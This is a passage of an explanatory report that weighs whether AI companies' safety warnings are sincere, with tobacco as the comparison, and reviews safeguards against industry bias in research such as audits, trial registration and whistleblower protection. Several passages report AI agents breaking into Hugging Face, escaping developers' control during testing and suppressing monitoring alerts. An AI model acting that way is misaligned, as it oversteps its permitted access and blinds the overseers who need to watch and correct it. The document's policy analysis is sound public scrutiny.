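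Whether Sacks is right depends on who would have to comply. Suppose assessments and audits cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. But if the law covers only the most advanced models, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to build one, and by then it is probably spending far more than $20 million on computing. Sacks's objection is much stronger if the law also covers the small, customised models that many businesses use. Some safety advocates worry about these models because anyone who downloads one may be able to remove its safeguards.

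Amodei's plan also includes a speed limit, which doesn't fit the accusation well because it would set back a leading company. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, a rival two months behind could catch up during it. If it applied to everyone, each company would keep its place, but the leader would still lose two or three months of progress.

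The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 gives critics a better argument. Curi reports that it would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and that it defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. A senior Anthropic official later retreated from parts of the bill. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them, and some state laws also define catastrophe by number of deaths. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He called its proposals vague and thought its real aim was to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it was working with both parties and with state governments.

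A weak national law that overrides stronger state laws would be a clear case of regulatory capture, and a company could promote one while sounding very worried about AI risks. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". That answers the objection if Anthropic keeps to that position when Congress writes a law.

Yew and Judge describe a subtler tactic, in which companies use their safety research to avoid binding rules. A company says its tests can show when a model has become dangerous, so the public can trust its voluntary promise to act on the results. When legislators propose compulsory tests, the company says the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called such tests "nascent" in 2023. In his 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei cited the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

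Both claims could be true, since a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too crude to write into a law that will be hard to change. Yew and Judge argue that a company which makes both claims gets to set the tests it is judged by, but they don't argue that the tests fail. Amodei's more recent proposal gives up much of this advantage, since it would make testing and outside audits compulsory.

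### Could the warnings be sincere?

The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all these accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim, Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He says that most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation.

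These figures make it very unlikely that company publicists invented the worry. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because they combine both groups. Many academics also have some financial tie to technology companies, as the counts of computer science professors showed. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. The figures don't amount to a scientific consensus on the size of the danger, since nearly half the respondents may have put it below 10%, though the agreement on safety research is much broader.

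Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%, and Bengio has said AI could be catastrophic. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander mentions this pointedly, though he rejects the same kind of argument from self-interest when critics make it against Anthropic.

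People who gave up money are more persuasive witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*), but it would be strange for Anthropic to arrange for an employee to accuse it of risking people's lives.

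Former employees are an unrepresentative sample, however. Anthropic recruits people partly by promising to be careful, so it attracts many who are already worried about AI. The resignations show that those who left were sincere, but not how many equally expert people disagree with them.

Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Amodei did not yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate on safety. He can't have invented these worries to sell Claude or raise Anthropic's share price.

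This proves less than Alexander thinks. Joel Morganroth also held his views on heart drugs before any company paid him, and the manufacturers still profited from making him prominent. Something similar may happen with AI founders. Someone who believes that AI could take over the world usually also believes that it will be enormously valuable, and investors may favour founders for the second belief without caring about the first. The founders would then be sincere, but money would still be part of the reason they became prominent.

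Good evidence supports Alexander's last claim, that the alleged plots would be stupid. In October 2026 members of Congress and White House advisers told Curi that AI leaders had become a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and the Federal Trade Commission was starting to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI. But bad results don't rule out a plan, and a company may accept some hostility now to get a favourable law later.

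A sincere person can also do harm. Alexander has defended what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as an openly aggressive plan to win the race, because each group decides that it is the good one and speeds up.

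In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wants to set an example that its rivals will have to follow, and denies that its strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also writes that good choices can make the risks "very small". A company that sells AI needs its customers to believe this reassurance as well as the warning. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it.

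### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Cigarette company heads publicly denied the dangers of smoking for decades. On 30 November 2026, within hours of each other, the leaders of three AI laboratories asked for limits on their own industry. Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block the training or release of a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, warning that something beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in charge.

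None of them proposed to stop. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Employees have spoken up too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tobacco company scientists, by contrast, put their worries in memos that the public didn't read until decades later. A company will find it much harder to deny a danger that its own staff have described publicly.

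AI companies are also less united than the cigarette makers who signed the Frank Statement. They have disagreed over the California bills and over how alarmed people should be. Such disagreement can help the public even when each company is selfish. General Motors had commercial reasons for wanting lead out of petrol, and regulators were still right to remove it. Likewise, showing that Anthropic or any other company would profit from a law is not enough to refute the case for it.

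Some of the feared harms lie in the future, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Researchers can study whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice or make teenagers lonelier much as they studied smoking. Hammond and Horn, for example, could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Researchers can't study human extinction this way, because there is only one world to observe and no one would survive to record the result.

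Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the size of the risk. The chance of ten such years in a row would be about 90% if the annual risk were 1%, and about 99% if it were 0.1%. Someone who initially considered those two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 48% after ten years without a catastrophe.

Climate scientists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, but they had a physical theory that predicted how much the planet would warm, and they could check its predictions within a few decades. AI researchers have no agreed formula that relates a model's abilities to the chance that people lose control of it. They can test for some of the abilities involved, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, but they disagree about what the results imply for more powerful systems. An expert can therefore honestly doubt the danger for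 longer than one could honestly doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. A company could exploit this uncertainty by playing down the danger or exaggerating it.

### What each view predicts

| View | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The old pattern is returning | Companies dispute the dangers and ask for more proof before any rules | Many fought SB 1047, but the heads of leading laboratories now publicly ask for binding rules |
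| The warnings are a tactic | Warnings begin when they become profitable, and companies prefer rules that cost them little | Amodei's worries predate his company, but Anthropic's bill would have overridden state laws |
| The warnings are sincere | Warnings predate the companies, and people accept losses because of them | Some employees gave up fortunes, and Anthropic delayed a model, but development has sped up |

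Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September 2026 why companies needed the government's approval to slow down. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to less careful rivals. That is a good reason to want a law, but it also gives every company an excuse not to act first.

At first Anthropic did badly on this test. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that the company was restraining itself. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

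Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic then gave up time by postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

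A six-week delay is a real but modest sacrifice. If Anthropic now does in six months what took it twelve a year ago, the delay stretches the six months to about seven and a half, which reverses roughly a quarter of the acceleration for one model. A cynic would expect a company to accept about this much delay for good publicity, but a sincere executive in a race might also think it was the longest delay the company could risk.

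Companies may gain most by announcing some risks and keeping quiet about others. A warning that AI in general might escape control spreads the blame across the industry, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. But a report that one company's model caused a particular incident gives regulators and lawyers evidence to use against that company. Companies that follow this incentive will warn openly about distant risks but be slow to disclose their own failures.

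Some of the companies' conduct is consistent with an incentive to withhold information about incidents. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 but did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. According to Curi, the company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official said it had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete, which is reasonable if the reviews were quick. OpenAI, by contrast, invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so companies do not always act on this incentive.

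Legislation would be a harder test of the companies' support for regulation than essays are. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, the laboratories had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House but, as VandeHei and Allen point out, there were no new laws. A company risks little by supporting regulation in general while Congress is unlikely to pass any. If Congress takes up a bill that would let officials delay a profitable model, the companies will have to support it or explain what is wrong with it. Many of them already faced that choice over SB 1047 and opposed the bill.

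## Which safeguards against industry bias have worked, and would they work for AI?

Journal editors, courts and legislators have tried many ways to limit industry's influence on research, usually after a scandal, but have rarely tested whether they work. The evidence is strongest for registering studies before they start and for preventing companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Disclosure of interests is much more common, but the evidence for it is weaker.

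### Disclosure of interests

To help readers decide how much to trust a study, journals ask researchers to declare who has paid them. A declaration doesn't change the study, so it helps only if researchers make it and readers take it into account.

Many technology researchers don't disclose their company ties. In social media research, authors disclosed fewer than half of these ties in their articles. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but they found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company's money. This is a rough comparison because it compares a number of people with a number of papers. They also found authors who named a company as their funder and still declared no competing interests, which looks more like confusion about the rules than an attempt to hide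 anything.

Readers may not act on declarations of interest either. In a randomised trial at an emergency medicine journal, published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues found that reviewers who saw authors' declarations rated manuscripts no differently from reviewers who did not.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose repeated reminders, a database of interests shared by journals, and penalties as severe as retraction. In AI, the rules would also need to cover free computing power, early access to unreleased models and shares that former employees still hold. Shares worth millions give a former employee a bigger stake than a small grant would.

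### Registering studies in advance

Researchers register a trial by publicly recording, before it starts, what they will measure and ideally how they will analyse it. In the earlier example, a company ran 24 trials of two antidepressants and published 14. A registry would have revealed the other ten. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling patients.

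In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 did. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Because the trials were publicly funded, they show how much freedom researchers had to find a good result, but they don't show how far companies abused that freedom. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs is more relevant to industry bias. It found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank as registration became compulsory.

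Registration has worked less well in technology research. Meta and a group of academics registered their plans for studying the 2020 US election and cited the registration as assurance that they had hidden nothing. One of the resulting papers disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan. Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study, and reviewers did not know this when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a factory that fits air filters only while someone is measuring its pollution.

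A company can also look at its own data first and register only the studies it knows will turn out in its favor. Journals make this easier by letting companies skip the ethics review required of academics. If companies had to seek approval for every study on people, outsiders could at least count how many were never published.

An AI developer could register the tests it will use to decide whether to release a model, along with the results that would count as dangerous. Registering every test would be impractical, because developers run small ones constantly. An outside body would have to keep the register and check that the developer released the same model it had tested. Otherwise a developer could temporarily change the product during the study, as Meta did.

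### Money from an independent body

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set it up in 1980, and each side provides about half of its core funding. A committee of scientists, rather than the funders, selects and oversees the research, a separate committee reviews it, and the institute publishes the results whether or not they suit either side.

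The Health Effects Institute's best-known test began in 1993, when researchers at Harvard reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the institute, which commissioned an independent reanalysis. In 2000 the new team confirmed the finding and put the difference at 28%. Because carmakers had helped to pay for the reanalysis, they could not easily dismiss the result. But this is one case, and nobody has systematically compared the institute's findings with those of other funders.

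Independent money can also make bias worse. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a public funder to their model of a company that supports researchers whose methods already favor its drug. The public funder supports anyone who runs enough experiments. Company money helps researchers reach that threshold, so those whose methods favor the drug often get money from both funders. In the simulations, this made the research community less likely to reach the right answer.

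In the earlier example, ten laboratories ran 75 experiments each, and four of the laboratories used a flattering method. A company paid for 100 more experiments at each of those four, which raised a newcomer's chance of learning the method from 40% to 61%. Suppose a public agency then pays for another 400 experiments. If it gives them to the four most productive laboratories, which are the ones the company funded, the chance rises to 1,100 out of 1,550, or 71%. If it ignores the experiments the company paid for, all ten laboratories look equally productive and get 40 each, and the chance falls to 860 out of 1,550, or 55%.

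Holman and Bruner therefore recommend that public funders ignore company-funded work when they judge applicants. They expect opposition, and the rule would disadvantage some researchers who do excellent work with company money. But the problem has arisen in practice, since many of the industry-funded researchers who tested the heart drugs also held government grants.

Industry bias could easily affect grant decisions in AI, where industry-funded papers are more likely than others to be highly cited. A grant committee that ranked applicants by citations would favour those with company backing. To avoid this, the committee would need to know which papers companies had supported, which depends on honest disclosure.

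An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would also need access to the companies' models and data. Carmakers had a reason to accept research they did not control, since the Environmental Protection Agency was going to regulate exhaust anyway. American AI companies have no federal regulator of that kind.

### Banning industry research bodies

The 1998 settlements closed three tobacco industry bodies, and a federal court later barred the American companies from recreating them. Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, was not bound by those cases. In 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged nearly $1 billion.

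For *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023), Legg, Clift and Gilmore monitored the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 items. The company funded the foundation on the condition that it research "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes. The original agreement described the foundation as free from the company's influence. In 2020 the two sides changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that they could exchange information.

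The foundation also found ways around journals' safeguards. On a publishing platform where authors invite their own reviewers, it chose one of its grantees to review its paper. The grantee praised the paper and declared no conflict of interest, while the other reviewer asked for several revisions. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers on the international tobacco control treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation that the journal did not declare. The publisher attached an expression of concern to all nine papers the following year. Another journal had cancelled a similar issue when its managing editor learned of the tobacco connection.

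Legg and colleagues conclude that the foundation resembled the bodies the settlements had closed. They looked for tactics from a list that two of them had helped to write, and they did not check how often the same features appear in research without tobacco funding. For example, a survey that asks people why they smoke counts as a match because it focuses on individuals rather than advertising. The undeclared links and the rewritten agreement are harder to explain innocently. The foundation ended its agreement with Philip Morris International in 2023 and has since changed its name.

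The ban therefore stopped particular companies but did not end the practice. A similar ban on AI companies would be hard to justify at present, because no court has made findings against them like those against the cigarette makers, and because their laboratories produce much of the evidence about AI risks. A ban on secret funding would be easier to defend, but it would not have covered the foundation, whose funder was public from the start.

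### Compulsory access to data

Companies that share data voluntarily can decide what to share and when. Academics in Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for data, then published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but the academics had no other data to check Meta's data against. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

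The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers internal data on request, so they can study risks to society. The procedure for these requests opened in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It is too early to tell whether the law has changed what researchers find. The law applies to a chatbot only if the Commission classifies it as a very large platform or search engine.

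For AI, the most valuable data would be conversation logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so researchers would probably have to work inside a secure system and take out only summary results. Legislators would also need to require companies to share their data, because the 1998 American data access law let companies examine their critics' data without sharing their own.

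### Protecting whistleblowers

Whistleblowers took considerable personal risks to expose Brown & Williamson's files and Facebook's studies of teenagers. Their cases show how valuable a leak can be, but not whether legal protection leads to more leaks.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, includes protection for whistleblowers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state's general whistleblower law protects only employees, and only when they report lawbreaking. Both limits matter for AI because companies often hire contractors to test models for safety, and a new kind of risk may not involve breaking any law.

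SB 53 partly closes the second gap by letting some employees report a serious danger to the public. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem is less well protected. A stronger law would cover all staff, contractors and outside investigators such as METR's.

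### Releasing documents through lawsuits

Court cases produced most of the evidence about what tobacco companies knew, but they took a long time. Minnesota's settlement opened the companies' files 44 years after the Frank Statement. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company.

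California's suit against OpenAI could become the first major source of internal documents about AI risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He had already subpoenaed the company, and says it responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

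The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The documents could matter more to researchers than any of these remedies, but researchers may never see them because the two sides could settle privately or a judge could keep trade secrets sealed.

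OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the two published reports on the break-in. Bonta's complaint cites some of OpenAI's disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This is a legitimate use of public evidence, but it may lead other companies to publish less.

### Fifteen ways to get evidence before a lawsuit

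A law that requires companies to record and report risks would remove much of the advantage they gain by staying silent. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such laws, none of which limits what a developer may build or assumes that a particular risk is real.

| Purpose | Goals | Laws enacted by late 2026 | Voluntary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give governments expertise and an overview | Government AI institutes; a register of advanced models | EU developers must notify the Commission of the most powerful models | The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release |
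| Describe the model | Intended uses and basic facts; computing power used; security measures; shutdown procedures | The EU requires technical documentation; California requires published safety frameworks | Some companies publish more detail than the law requires |
| Assess the danger | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release | California and the EU require risk assessments from some developers | Six companies have promised to hire external auditors |
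| Let others check | Access to the documents; comparison with other developers' documents in court; whistleblower protection; incident reports; labels on AI-made content | California and the EU require incident reports and protect some whistleblowers | OpenAI invited METR to investigate |

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. It had not met the goal of letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. They judged that the United States had fully met only one goal, by having a government AI institute.

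Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would be a burden, but the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence. The second reply is convincing. The first doesn't apply to smaller companies, which is a reason to limit the duties to the most expensive models, even though cost is a crude measure of danger.

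American states have since passed laws of this kind. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and send the state's emergency office assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

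GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as aiming to generate evidence for future policy by having companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check those disclosures. Outsiders will see only part of that evidence because, according to CalMatters, incident reports and assessments of risks from companies' internal use of models are exempt from public records requests.

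The law is also weaker than its earlier drafts. A California Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In November 2026 the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

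Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

### The auditors promised at the White House

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. Six of them signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies set deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They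 also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will also hire their own auditors.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested that arrangement in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

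The six AI companies could do the same by paying into a fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. Rechecking the results would be harder, because there is no agreed measure of a model's safety comparable to a pollution reading from a chimney, but a second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

### What evidence reaches regulators

US agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule. This can bring good evidence to officials, but a well-resourced company could also use it to overwhelm them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

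In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, even though the industry calls for evidence-based policy.

Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. When they did, 64% of that work had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made more than half of all self-citations.

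Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence that companies capture regulators through information. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, which the study did not cover. Counting citations also can't show which evidence persuaded anyone. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they mentioned a public comment.
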